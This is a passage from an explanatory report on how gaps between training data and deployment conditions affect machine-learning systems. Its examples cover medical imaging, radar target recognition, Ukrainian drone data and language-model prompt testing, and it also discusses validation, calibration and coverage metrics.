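Most developers have at least a few real examples. They can try to supplement these by pretraining on other data, simulating more examples, borrowing data from others, or collecting the specific examples they lack.

### Pretraining on broad data

Pretraining requires a very large general collection of unlabelled data and a small labelled collection for the task. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model learns from the general collection. Software hides part of each example, such as a patch of an image or a word in a sentence, and training adjusts the model until it fills the gap well. The hidden part serves as the label. As the model trains, its internal representations come to place similar things close together. Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on the small labelled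 set. Since the representations already separate features such as wheels and bushes, the labelled examples need only establish which combinations of features identify a particular vehicle or disease.

Pretraining can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In Nature Medicine in 2025, Siyuan Yan and colleagues described PanDerm, a model for skin diseases pretrained on more than two million images from 11 clinical institutions. In tests on 28 benchmarks, it often outperformed existing models while using only 10% of the labelled data. The robot in the earlier experiments could hardly pour water without pretraining.

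Ukrainian developers have used the same approach in combat by retraining publicly available models on classified footage. In Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) says the resulting systems can often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* cites the same research and reports that the chance of a hit rose three- or fourfold. These figures don't come from a controlled test, and they describe the performance of the whole drone rather than the effect of retraining alone. Much of the gain may come from the drone steering itself to the target. Steckler and Winter-Levy note that most failures stem from the radio link to a human pilot, which such a drone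 no longer needs.

Pretraining fills gaps in general visual knowledge if the broad collection contains something similar to what the system will meet. It cannot show the system what a vehicle looks like if no camera has recorded it, or teach what a sight means locally, even when the collection includes that sight. A broad collection of one kind of data may not be enough either, as SARATR-X's failure on new scenes showed. PanDerm's two million images come from clinics, so whatever those clinics rarely photograph is probably rare in the model's training data too.

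Fine-tuning also does not reduce the number of examples needed for testing. Mock and colleagues insist that developers test each application on data from its own domain, however capable the underlying model is. If a hospital has 230 labelled cases and uses 200 for fine-tuning, only 30 remain for testing. Even if the system gets all 30 right, its true failure rate could still be 10%.

### Simulating radar images of known vehicles

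A developer who has no real radar images of a vehicle can simulate them. A radar simulator takes a three-dimensional computer model of the vehicle, a description of its materials and the radar's settings, and calculates the echoes from any direction. Nobody has to label the images by hand, because the developer already knows which vehicle they show. But every simulation simplifies, so a network may learn features of the simulated images that real ones lack. Engineers call the resulting loss of accuracy the gap between simulation and reality.

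Nathan Inkawhich and colleagues seemed for a time to have almost closed this gap when their networks, trained only on simulated images, identified 91% of the vehicles in real ones. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) argued in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* that the test had been too easy. The makers of the simulated dataset had used computer models of the same vehicles that the radar later recorded, and had adjusted those models using notes and photographs from the recording campaign. They had also shifted each real image to line up with its simulated counterpart, which requires knowing in advance which vehicle the real image shows.

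Camus and colleagues work for the company that develops MOCEM, a radar simulator for the French defence ministry. They used it to simulate the ten MSTAR vehicles under more realistic conditions. They knew the radar's characteristics but took the vehicle models from the internet, one for each type. Many of the models had errors that affect how a vehicle appears on radar. The model of a ZIL-131 truck was 40 cm too long and lacked its front winch. A bulldozer's blade was raised in the simulation but lay on the ground in the real recordings.

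The method that had scored 91% now identified only 20% of the vehicles in real images, and the best of the earlier methods identified 27%. Random guessing would give 10%. Randomly shifting the training images by a few pixels, so that the networks could not rely on a vehicle's exact position, raised the best result to 54%. Training had gone smoothly, so the developers had no warning before they tried real images. To check that their simulator was not to blame, Camus and colleagues returned to the older dataset, undid the alignment and added other variants of two vehicles. The best result there dropped from 91% to 49%.

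They then changed the training in two ways. With domain randomisation, software varies the resolution, the brightness and texture of the ground, the sensor noise and the vehicle's position in the simulated images at every pass. It also deletes half of the brightest reflections at random. This is meant to vary the simulated images so much that real ones fall within their range. With adversarial training, software alters each image slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error, so that the network stops depending on tiny details. Together with a larger network and some averaging of predictions, these changes raised accuracy to 75%.

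Randomisation improved results by 25 percentage points compared with a badly chosen brightness for the ground, but by only 7 compared with a brightness close to the real value. Its main benefit was therefore that developers didn't need to know the real brightness. Adversarial training added 16 points. Results still varied widely between vehicles, from 96% for a self-propelled gun to 48% for a scout car.

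The 75% accuracy is not directly comparable with the 95% or more that networks reach after training on real MSTAR images, because those networks are tested on the same individual vehicles they were trained on. When Camus and colleagues trained a network on real images of one T-72 tank, it identified that tank 93% of the time and other T-72s 72% of the time. Their simulation-trained networks identified T-72s 77% of the time. For the BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle, the corresponding figures were 80%, 68% and 80%. These results cover only two vehicle types and compare an older network with a newer and larger one, so they do not establish that simulation is better. They do suggest that rough simulated images can be about as useful as real images of a different vehicle of the same type.

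Simulating training data requires developers to know what the target looks like. Simulation can fill in missing angles, backgrounds and sensor settings for a T-72, because computer models of the tank are freely available. It cannot do so for a vehicle that an enemy has kept hidden, or for improvised armour that soldiers have recently welded on, until someone has seen and modelled it.

### Generated images and simulated decisions

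Generative models, which produce new images resembling those in their training data, need earlier images of the target but no three-dimensional model of it. *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (2024) explains that there are few suitable satellite images of nuclear power plants, so a generative model trained on those images produces little variety. The procedure also starts from its makers' idea of what a plant looks like, so the results would presumably not include a plant built to conceal its purpose.

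Generated images may also be worse training data than the real images the generator learned from. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) summarises a comparison by Geng and colleagues, who trained some classifiers on images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and others on relevant real images selected from the generator's own training data. The classifiers trained on generated images did consistently worse. A developer who can search the generator's training data should therefore do so before generating images.

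Artificial images work better as a supplement to real ones than as a replacement. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which adding artificial images to real ones clearly improved the detection of military objects. How realistic and varied the simulations were both affected the size of the improvement. The combination presumably works because a few real images can correct what the artificial ones get wrong.

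Simulation has a much weaker basis for human decisions than for physical processes. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about how people will interact, for which accurate models are lacking. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* (2021) quotes a warning that simulations of strategic decisions may correspond so little to the real world that algorithms trained on them will be "effectively useless". Engineers can check the equations behind simulated radar echoes against measurements, but a simulated enemy commander's choices depend on what the programmers believe about enemy commanders. A system trained on those choices will learn the programmers' beliefs, however many crises are simulated.

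### Why adding another hospital can make a model worse

Forty hospitals that each see five cases of a rare disease a year could train a model on 200 cases if they pooled a year of records. They would first have to agree on what counts as a case and convert their records to one format. They could then merge the records, or leave them in place and send the model from hospital to hospital. Pooling works well for conditions that are rare everywhere, but only if at least one hospital has recorded them.

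Adding data from another hospital can also do harm. In *When More Is Less* (2023), Rhys Compton, Lily Zhang and colleagues trained models on four public collections of chest X-rays to recognise nine conditions. They compared models trained on one hospital's data with models trained on data from two. In 43% of the settings, adding the second hospital's data made the model less accurate on its worst-served group of patients, measured across both hospitals, even though the added data made the training set more like the test set.

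The cause was the hospital shortcut. In the earlier invented example, 40% of hospital A's X-rays show pneumonia and 2% of hospital B's do. A model trained only on A's images gains nothing from the traces that A's scanners leave, because every image has them. Once B's images join the training set, the traces help predict pneumonia. The odds of pneumonia are 2 to 3 at A and 1 to 49 at B, so recognising that an image came from B rather than A cuts the odds by a factor of about 33 before the model uses any evidence from the lungs. The model can then easily miss pneumonia in a patient at B. Compton and colleagues found that balancing the data, so that the disease is equally common in both sources, sometimes fixed this problem but not always.

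*The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) found a similar problem in health data from several sources, where adding a source could lower both overall accuracy and accuracy for the worst-off group. More examples reduce the random error in what a model learns, but a dissimilar source also makes the training set less like the patients the model will serve. When the second effect is larger, adding the source makes the model less accurate for those patients. Shen and colleagues suggest measuring how far a candidate source differs from the intended patients before adding it. A hospital can also train the model with and without the new source and compare the results on its own patients, if it has enough of them to detect a difference.

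### Ukraine's battlefield data

Armed forces can pool data as well. In March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allied countries could train models on millions of drone videos and other records of the war. Britain signed an agreement to do so on 24 August. By September its defence ministry was inviting up to a dozen companies to propose uses for Ukraine's platform, Avengers AI Labs. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the platform holds more than five million labelled frames, along with sensor data on tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Ukraine anonymises the data and delays their release to protect its troops. Companies must work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Britain was considering the data for "decision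 support and target identification functions".

Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, reports a claim by Ukraine's defence ministry that systems trained on the data analyse over 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. It is unclear what the 70% is a share of. If it is a share of only the targets that Ukrainian forces eventually found, the share of all targets, including those never found, is lower.

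Even an accurate figure would describe only Ukraine. Steckler and Winter-Levy argue that American and Israeli combat data cannot substitute for Ukraine's because they come largely from overhead surveillance and operations against much weaker opponents. By the same reasoning, Ukraine's data may be a poor substitute elsewhere. In the opinion piece *The Combat Data Market*, ghostfleet doubts that the footage will suit jungle, maritime terrain or Pacific islands. The Australian Army Research Centre similarly wants planners to account for differences between theatres when they apply the war's military lessons. These are all arguments, and no one seems to have published a test of how a model trained on this footage performs in another theatre.

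Some of what a model learns from the footage should apply elsewhere. A T-72 has much the same shape everywhere, and British developers probably have few images of one under fire filmed from a small drone. But the surroundings will differ, and a vehicle's type may not indicate its side in the same way, since several NATO members have also operated T-72s. The data also become outdated. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian firms training small models on small datasets so that they can retrain quickly as the battlefield changes. If models need frequent retraining on the front where the data originate, the delay that protects Ukrainian soldiers makes the data somewhat less useful to Ukraine's partners.

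### Collecting the cases that are missing

The remaining remedy is to identify the cases missing from the training set and collect them. Developers first measure errors separately for each condition. They then collect examples where errors are high, retrain the model and test it again on fresh cases. The income model improved this way with the records of 250 educated Puerto Ricans.

Few images in public skin cancer collections are recorded as showing dark skin. Dermatologists often classify skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, very pale, to type VI, the darkest. In a 2022 review for The Lancet Digital Health, David Wen and colleagues examined 21 public collections containing 106,950 images. Only 2,436 images had a recorded skin type, and of these, ten showed type V skin and one showed type VI. Some of the other images may show dark skin, but without a record, nobody can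 select them for training or check how well a model does on them.

Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) assembled a set of 656 images from Stanford's clinics to fill part of this gap, with similar numbers from the light, middle and dark parts of the scale. Three existing programs did much worse on it than in their original tests, and worse on dark skin than on light. Fine-tuning on a few hundred well-chosen images from the set removed the difference in performance between light and dark skin, which training on a hundred thousand other images had not done. However, the images for fine-tuning and testing came from the same clinics, so the result may not hold in another hospital.

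Newer collections are larger. In 2024 researchers at Google and Stanford released a set of more than 10,000 photographs from members of the American public, recruited through search advertisements. The set includes estimates of each contributor's skin tone. But most of the photographs show common complaints such as rashes and allergies, so it adds few images of skin cancer on dark skin, which is rare as well as under-recorded.

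Directed collection works only when someone has noticed a gap and can obtain the missing examples. It cannot produce examples of an event that has never occurred, and an adversary that learns what a force is collecting can change its camouflage. Not every known gap is worth the expense of filling, as Alloula and colleagues' results with X-rays showed.

### When more data means more surveillance

Collecting more data on a group of people also means observing them more closely, and some members of such groups object. In 2017 the programmer Nabil Hassein argued against efforts to make facial recognition work better on Black faces. He reasoned that police would use the improved software against Black communities, so those communities had no reason to help improve it. The writer Zoé Samudzi made a similar argument in 2019. On this view, the gap in the data gives people some protection, and those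 who campaign to fill it treat a question of power as one of accuracy.

Collecting data can itself be exploitative. In 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contractors working for Google had sought out people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, and offered them five-dollar gift cards for scans of their faces. Some of the workers said they had been told to hide what the scans were for. Google said it wanted its phones to recognise a wide range of faces, and suspended the project.

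One reply is that a gap in the training data gives little protection if the authorities use the system anyway. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he did not commit, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to an image from a shop's camera. Better training data might have prevented his arrest. Hassein's argument still holds, though, because accurate identification can also harm people if the purpose is bad, and a more accurate system would make it easier to track people at a protest.

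Another reply is that developers can collect less data, and on better terms. Volunteers who know the purpose can contribute images, as they did for the Google and Stanford collection, and a hospital can keep the records on its own computers. Testing also needs fewer people than training. If a system makes no mistakes on 300 volunteers from a neglected group, its failure rate for that group is probably below 1%, by the rule of three. These safeguards address complaints about how people's data are gathered, but not the complaint that the finished system will be used against them.

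The remaining option is to restrict the system's use instead of extending the data. San Francisco did this in 2019, when it barred its police and other city departments from using facial recognition. A narrower restriction lets a system operate only on the cases that its training data cover and sends the rest to a person. Either way, the people missing from the data lose whatever benefit the system would have brought them. That loss is small if the system's main purpose is to find and detain people, but it is serious for a skin cancer program, because patients with dark skin would go without a tool that helps others. Most of these patients would presumably prefer to be in the data if they could trust the hospital with it.

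Military systems raise the same choice. CIGI gives the example of a program that classifies people as combatants because they carry weapons, and is then used in a region where civilians customarily carry them. To correct the error with data, a force would have to watch armed civilians and collect many images of their daily lives. It could instead forbid the program to treat a weapon as evidence that someone is a combatant, which requires no images.

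## Testing whether the data fit the next situation

Restricting a system to the cases its training data cover requires comparing those data with the conditions in which it will operate. This comparison can begin before anyone tests a model.

### Counting combinations of conditions

Software engineers often test combinations of settings, because nearly all failures come from a few components acting together. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, apply this idea to data. A developer describes each example by a few factors, such as terrain, light and viewing angle, each with a limited set of values. A t-way combination specifies the values of t factors, so "desert at night" is a two-way combination, or pair. The t-way combinatorial coverage of a dataset is:

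number of t-way combinations in the dataset ÷ number of valid t-way combinations

Suppose a training set contains desert scenes by day and by night, all from an oblique angle. With two terrains (desert and snow), two times of day and two angles (oblique and vertical), 12 pairs of conditions are possible. The training set contains five of them: desert-day, desert-night, desert-oblique, day-oblique and night-oblique, so its coverage is 5/12, or 0.42.

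This measure counts every possible pair, including many that the system may never meet. Set difference combinatorial coverage compares the training set with data from the new situation instead:

number of t-way combinations in the new data but not in the training data ÷ number of t-way combinations in the new data

A high score means poor coverage, despite the name. Suppose the new situation contains a snow scene by day from an oblique angle and a desert scene at night from directly above, which together give six pairs of conditions. The training set includes day-oblique and desert-night but not the other four (snow-day, snow-oblique, desert-vertical and night-vertical), so the score is 4/6, or 0.67.

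Counting pairs of values can reveal gaps that counting single values would miss. In Shaya's experiment with an incomplete library, the training set contained every vehicle type and both angles, but ten types never appeared at 60 degrees. However, a pair counts as covered if it appears even once, so a single image of snow by day would be enough to cover that pair.

Cody and colleagues tested the measure on handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on 10,000 digits at each of several rotations. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, its average brightness, and its region on a map of overall appearance that another network produced. An image counted as uncovered if any of its six pairs of factor values was missing from the upright images. The table shows the results for five rotations.

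| Rotation | Covered images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9,839 | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 9,625 | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 8,317 | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 7,874 | 31% | 10% |
| 90° | 6,848 | 21% | 9% |

The network was less accurate on uncovered images at every rotation, but it could also do badly on covered ones. At 90 degrees, more than two-thirds of the images counted as covered, and the network got only 21% of those right.

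The score for a whole set of images was even less informative. The share of pairs in the rotated images that were missing from the upright ones was 5% at 30 degrees and 7% at 60 degrees, although overall accuracy fell from 75% to 27%. The share of pairs in the upright images that were missing from the rotated ones rose steadily as accuracy fell, from 4% to 28%. But this second share measures how much of the old situation has disappeared, and a developer looking for gaps in the training set would not normally calculate it.

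When Cody and colleagues left out the map of appearance, the measure no longer correlated with accuracy, because rotation hardly changes loops or brightness. The measure therefore depends on naming the right factors. If the Air Force's developers had recorded terrain and light but not viewing angle, the images that Simpson's recogniser got wrong might have counted as covered.

Critics doubt that coverage is useful at all. In 2019 Zenan Li and colleagues criticised measures of coverage for the internal activity of neural networks, and Cody and colleagues summarise two of their objections. The first is that dividing continuous quantities into bands creates a space in which natural inputs are sparse and inputs designed to fool a network are abundant. The second is that coverage does not correlate with errors on natural inputs. The set difference measure partly answers the first objection, because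 it counts only combinations that occur in the data. The digit results show that coverage can correlate with errors, but they come from one easy dataset with an artificial change.

Cody and Freeman (2023) acknowledge in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* that coverage measures are useful on some datasets and not on others. They tried to fix this by re-describing the data so that examples of different classes lay further apart. Across six public datasets, this made the measure better at distinguishing a model's errors from its correct answers in 10 of 18 comparisons, worse in three and no different in five. But the method used the labels of all the data, including the test cases, and a developer facing a new situation would not have those labels. They also measured the share of value combinations in the training data that were missing from each group of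 test cases. A small group of errors will lack more of these combinations than a large group of correct answers, so group size may explain part of the difference between the groups.

The list of missing pairs is more useful than the score, because a score of 0.67 doesn't predict any particular error rate. If the list includes snow by day, a developer can collect data for it, or a commander can avoid using the system in those conditions. Making the list requires no access to the model, which helps governments that buy systems without the right to inspect them.

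### Holding out a whole hospital, year or operation

To measure errors, developers have to run the model on examples it has not seen, and the result depends on how they choose those examples. Suppose they have 1,000 scans from each of ten hospitals and randomly set aside a fifth for testing. For each test scan, the training set then contains about 800 scans from the same hospital, made with the same machines and routines. Some may show the same patient. This test estimates how well the model will do on more scans from those ten hospitals.

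Checking whether a model will work at a hospital that supplied no data requires a different test. Developers can train on nine hospitals and test on the tenth, repeating this so that each hospital is the test site once. They can also train on data up to 2023 and test on data from 2024, or hold out all the data from one military operation. Shortcuts that work only at the training sites stop helping in such a test, even if nobody has noticed them. Blanking out the vehicle in a radar image checks only for a shortcut that someone already suspects.

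Results on new data can differ greatly from those in internal tests. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a systematic review, includes a study of movement and handwriting data from speakers of several languages. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on patients and on healthy people, was about 82% in internal tests. When the researchers held out one language at a time, it fell to between 38% and 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Other models in the review did no worse on new data. One trained on a public collection of brain scans scored 96.4% in internal tests and 98.2% at a hospital in Jammu, India.

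A held-out site is a fair test only if it is really new. Data from a sister hospital with the same scanners may contain the same shortcuts, and a site becomes part of development if developers adjust the model after seeing its results there. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* recommends that researchers state which kind of test they used, because a random split, another edition of the same public dataset and a group of other hospitals provide different levels of evidence. Only 18.8% of the studies in that review used external validation, which means testing on data from a place or time that contributed nothing to training.

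### How much performance falls at other hospitals

In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed 86 medical imaging algorithms from 83 studies that reported both internal and external results. Performance was lower on external data for 81% of the algorithms. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by at least 0.05 for 49% and by at least 0.10 for 24%. None of the study characteristics they examined was associated with the size of the drop, so a reader could not have used them to predict which algorithms would do badly elsewhere.

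The studies covered different diseases and used different measures, so Yu and colleagues could not combine their results into one average. They also warn that studies with poor results may have gone unpublished, in which case the true drops would be larger. The brain tumour review suggests a similar bias, because researchers with strong methods may be more willing to test them elsewhere.

Newer reviews find modest average drops with wide variation. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) found only six studies that met its criteria. The median drop in AUC (area under the curve, the measure of correct ranking reported for the sepsis model) was about 0.03. The largest drop in specificity, the share of healthy patients whom a model correctly clears, was from 94% to 70%, among older patients in one small study of neck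 fractures. Specificity rose in two of the other studies.

*Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* combined results from several studies and found an AUC of 0.93 in internal tests and 0.90 in external ones. Sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom a model detects, was 89% in internal tests and 83% in external ones. The internal and external results came from different sets of studies, so the differences between them don't measure how much the same models' performance dropped.

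An average across studies is a poor guide to how a model will perform at any one hospital. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* estimated an average sensitivity of 0.77 in internal tests (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.81). The 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, was 0.57 to 0.89. The wider range matters more to a hospital adopting such a model, because the hospital's own result could fall anywhere within it.

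### One external test or repeated local ones

Because results vary so much, some researchers reject the idea that passing an external test validates a model. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons: patients differ between places, measurement procedures differ too, and both change over time. The paper recommends measuring how much performance varies, monitoring it and updating models when necessary.

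In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly. They point out that researchers often choose external datasets because the data are available, not because they resemble the patients the model will serve. Many models also use information about how a hospital operates, so they would question how a model that predicts readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

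A hospital can first test the model on its old records and then run it in "silent mode", in which software stores the predictions without showing them to staff. The hospital later compares the predictions with what happened to the patients. Silent mode also avoids a problem like the one in the case of the pneumonia patients with asthma. When staff act on an alert, early treatment may prevent the predicted illness, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. Repeated tests after the model goes into use have this problem because staff can see the predictions, so a hospital may need to return to silent mode from time to time.

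Local validation has weaknesses too. Small hospitals may not have enough cases. If 7% of patients develop sepsis, 500 hospital stays will include only about 35 cases. A model with a true sensitivity of 80% could easily detect from 23 to 32 of them, for a measured sensitivity of 66% to 91%. A model can also do well on a local test by relying on a shortcut specific to that hospital, which will fail when the hospital buys a new scanner. The proposal by Youssef and colleagues is a two-page letter with no experiment comparing the two approaches.

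External tests at several sites show whether a model has learned something that applies widely, and a local test shows whether it works in one place now, so there is no need to abandon either. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* makes a sensible compromise by matching the tests to the planned use. A hospital that builds a model only for itself needs local tests over time, and external validation becomes important if others want to use the model.

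### Why stated confidence becomes unreliable

A model may still rank cases correctly in a new place but be poorly calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities don't match how often the outcomes occur. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of models for a cancer of the eye, describes a model with an AUC of 0.849 in internal tests and 0.861 on patients elsewhere, but poor calibration on the second group. Many studies don't check calibration. In *Machine Learning for Clinical Outcome Prediction After Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement*, a review of models for patients with a new heart valve, only 10 of 27 reports on predicting death gave a measure of it.

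Calibration fails even if only the frequency of a disease changes. In the earlier pneumonia example, an alarm was right half the time in an emergency department where one patient in ten had the disease. If the program still reports 50% in a clinic where one in a hundred has it, the figure is far too high. The correction uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

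new odds = old odds × (odds of the disease in the new place ÷ odds of the disease in the old place)

Here the old odds are 1, and the odds of the disease are 1/99 in the clinic and 1/9 in the emergency department. The new odds are 1/11, a probability of about 8%.

A clinic that doesn't know how common pneumonia is among its patients can estimate this from the share of patients who set off alarms. If p is the share with pneumonia, the share of alarms should be 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), because the program catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients. Alarms for 10.8% of patients imply that p is 1%. But this assumes that sick and healthy lungs look the same in both places. Suppose p is still 1%, but the clinic's scanner makes the program flag 15% of healthy patients. Alarms will then go off for 15.75% of patients, and the formula will give p as about 7%. If the program is adjusted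 to this estimate, it will report a 41% chance of pneumonia for each alarm, when the true figure is about 6%.

When the inputs look different from the training data, there may be no simple correction. Many classifiers add up evidence, and the total can keep growing as an input moves away from the training data. Suppose a recogniser treats brightness as evidence of a missile, and a brightness of 2 units gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. If the evidence grows in proportion to brightness, 4 units will give odds of 81 to 1, or about 99%, even if no training image was that bright. This may be how a model becomes more confident about inputs that its training data covers poorly.

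Developers can use held-out data to adjust a model's confidence, but the adjustment is reliable only for data of the same kind. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues showed this in 2019 by testing several methods on images and other data that they altered by increasing amounts. As the changes grew, the models' confidence generally matched their accuracy less closely, even with a standard adjustment that had worked well on the original data. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks was the most reliable method on the altered data, but it also became less reliable as the changes grew.

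### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers can add a detector that sends unfamiliar inputs to a person, rather than trusting the model's confidence. Some detectors flag inputs for which the model's highest predicted probability is low, so they have the weakness just described. Others measure how far the model's internal representation of an input is from its representations of the training examples. Developers then choose a threshold, often one that lets 95% of familiar inputs through.

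Such detectors can work well on obvious changes, such as an image from a new sensor or a photograph of something outside the model's categories, but most of their alarms may still be false. If 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 80 of them and also flags 5% of the familiar ones, it will send analysts 575 images, only 14% of them unfamiliar. The model may also have handled many of those 80 correctly, since unfamiliar inputs are not always hard.

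Several important failures occur on inputs that look familiar. A make of truck looks the same after it passes from enemies to allies, and an X-ray of infected lungs looks the same whether pneumonia is common or rare. A tank on a meadow may look familiar to a network that has learned to recognise meadows. Even images that look very different to a person can escape detection. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained generative models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on pictures of house numbers. The models assigned higher probability to the house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on.

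Comparing batches of inputs can reveal changes that no single input would show. If a model normally flags 10% of X-rays and flags 16% of this month's, something has probably changed. The cause could be an outbreak of pneumonia or a new scanner, so someone has to compare the model's answers with the correct ones for at least some of the cases. This test would also miss the hostile trucks, because the images and the model's answers could stay the same.

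### Equally accurate models that differ in use

Two models can score equally well on the same test and then perform differently in a new place. In a 2020 paper, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called the cause underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test do not determine which of many possible models will result from training.

They illustrated the problem with an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Suppose this growth rate is 0.2 a day. Transmission could be 0.3 and recovery 0.1, or transmission 0.5 and recovery 0.3, and both pairs fit the early data equally well. But in a standard epidemic model, 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and only about 9% with the second. More cases from the first week would not help much in choosing between the pairs.

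D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in medical models. They trained several networks to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random numbers used in training. The networks did about equally well on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Validating one trained model therefore doesn't validate others produced by the same method. If a supplier retrains a model, even on the same data, hospitals should repeat the tests for new conditions. Suppliers can also train several copies and choose the one that does best in those tests, provided they keep other new data for the final check.

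Other evidence suggests that ordinary test scores are more informative. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, by closely following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the best models on the old test were generally still the best on the new one. John Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that this holds for many changes of dataset, including satellite images from different years and regions. When they plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on the original kind, using a suitable scale, the points lay close to a straight line, a pattern they called "accuracy on the line".

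Where the line holds, developers can improve results in the new place by improving them in the old one. But accuracy can still be lower in the new place, as it was on the new ImageNet test. Miller and colleagues also found that the pattern broke down for tissue slides from different hospitals, where models with similar scores on the original kind of slide scored very differently on new ones. Damien Teney and colleagues later found real datasets on which the pattern was sometimes reversed, so choosing the model with the best ordinary score meant choosing a worse one for the new data. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that the line did not hold in their tabular data when the relation between inputs and outcome changed strongly.

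These findings are compatible with D'Amour's. The line appears when researchers compare models with a wide range of scores, such as 60% to 95%. A buyer usually chooses among a few models that all score about 95%, so small departures from the line matter more than the line itself. Nobody can know from the original data alone whether a new situation will follow the line.

### Prompts that resemble field reports

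General-purpose language models are harder to check for coverage because they learn from enormous collections of text that their developers rarely disclose in full. Testers can still check whether their prompts resemble what people will type in practice. *Women, Peace and Security Frameworks Must Apply to Defense AI* (Whelan and Frant, 2026) describes such a test by Our Secure Future, an organisation that promotes women's participation in peace and security. The test covered three leading models and 13 conflict scenarios, each written at three levels of detail.

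They scored the answers against the Women, Peace and Security framework, a set of commitments based on a UN Security Council resolution from 2000. The average score was 0.65 out of 1 when prompts named groups such as displaced women or female former fighters, but 0.08 when prompts took the sparse form of field reports. The testers treated any score below 0.2 as a failure to raise the framework's concerns at all. The score for recommending contact with affected communities fell from 0.71 to 0.22.

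Whelan and Frant, who ran the tests, are fellows of Our Secure Future and want defence organisations to write its benchmark into their contracts. Part of the drop is also unsurprising, since a model is likely to discuss displaced women when the prompt mentions them. Whelan and Frant claim that models adapted to the framework give more accurate answers, but a score for following the framework does not measure whether the advice was correct or led to better results.

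The test does show that these models' answers depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, so a buyer who tests a model only with detailed prompts may misjudge how it will respond to a terse report. This applies to any standard the buyer cares about, including the law of armed conflict. Whelan and Frant also report that instructions and reference documents improved the answers, from a grade between C– and D to an A when the model could consult national policy commitments. That experiment used a single prompt, and AI judges graded the answers before an expert reviewed the grades.

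Whelan and Frant say their results replicate those of *AI on the Frontline* (2025), a study by the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which advises on conflict resolution. IFIT gave three prompts to six models, and its reviewers scored the anonymised answers against the institute's own criteria. The average score was 26.7 out of 100. Nearly all the models gave extensive advice without first asking about the situation, which matches Whelan and Frant's finding that models seldom sought more context. But IFIT did not compare detailed prompts with sparse ones, so its study does not confirm the drop from 0.65 to 0.08.

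Test results for these models also go out of date quickly. According to War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, developers update the most advanced models every few months, and a Pentagon strategy from January 2026 requires the department to adopt new ones within 30 days of release. The article also says the department relies on benchmarks from vendors. A vendor is unlikely to have tested its model on the military's own reports, many of which are classified.

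### An operation that has not happened

Every held-out set comes from the past. Suppose a force has data from five operations and tests a recogniser on each in turn, training it on the other four. The most favourable assumption is that the next operation is like another random draw from the same pool. Each of the six operations is then equally likely to have the worst result. The recogniser therefore has a one in six chance of doing worse in the next operation than in any of the five tests, and the tests put no limit on how much worse it could do.

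The real chance may be higher, because operations are not random draws. The reasons a government goes to war in a new region may also make that region unlike the earlier ones. Its opponents will have studied how it fought before. If they learn that its software finds launchers near main roads, they can move the launchers, and the test data will then describe behaviour that the software helped to end. Testing on held-out images of the old launchers cannot detect this change, however many images are used.

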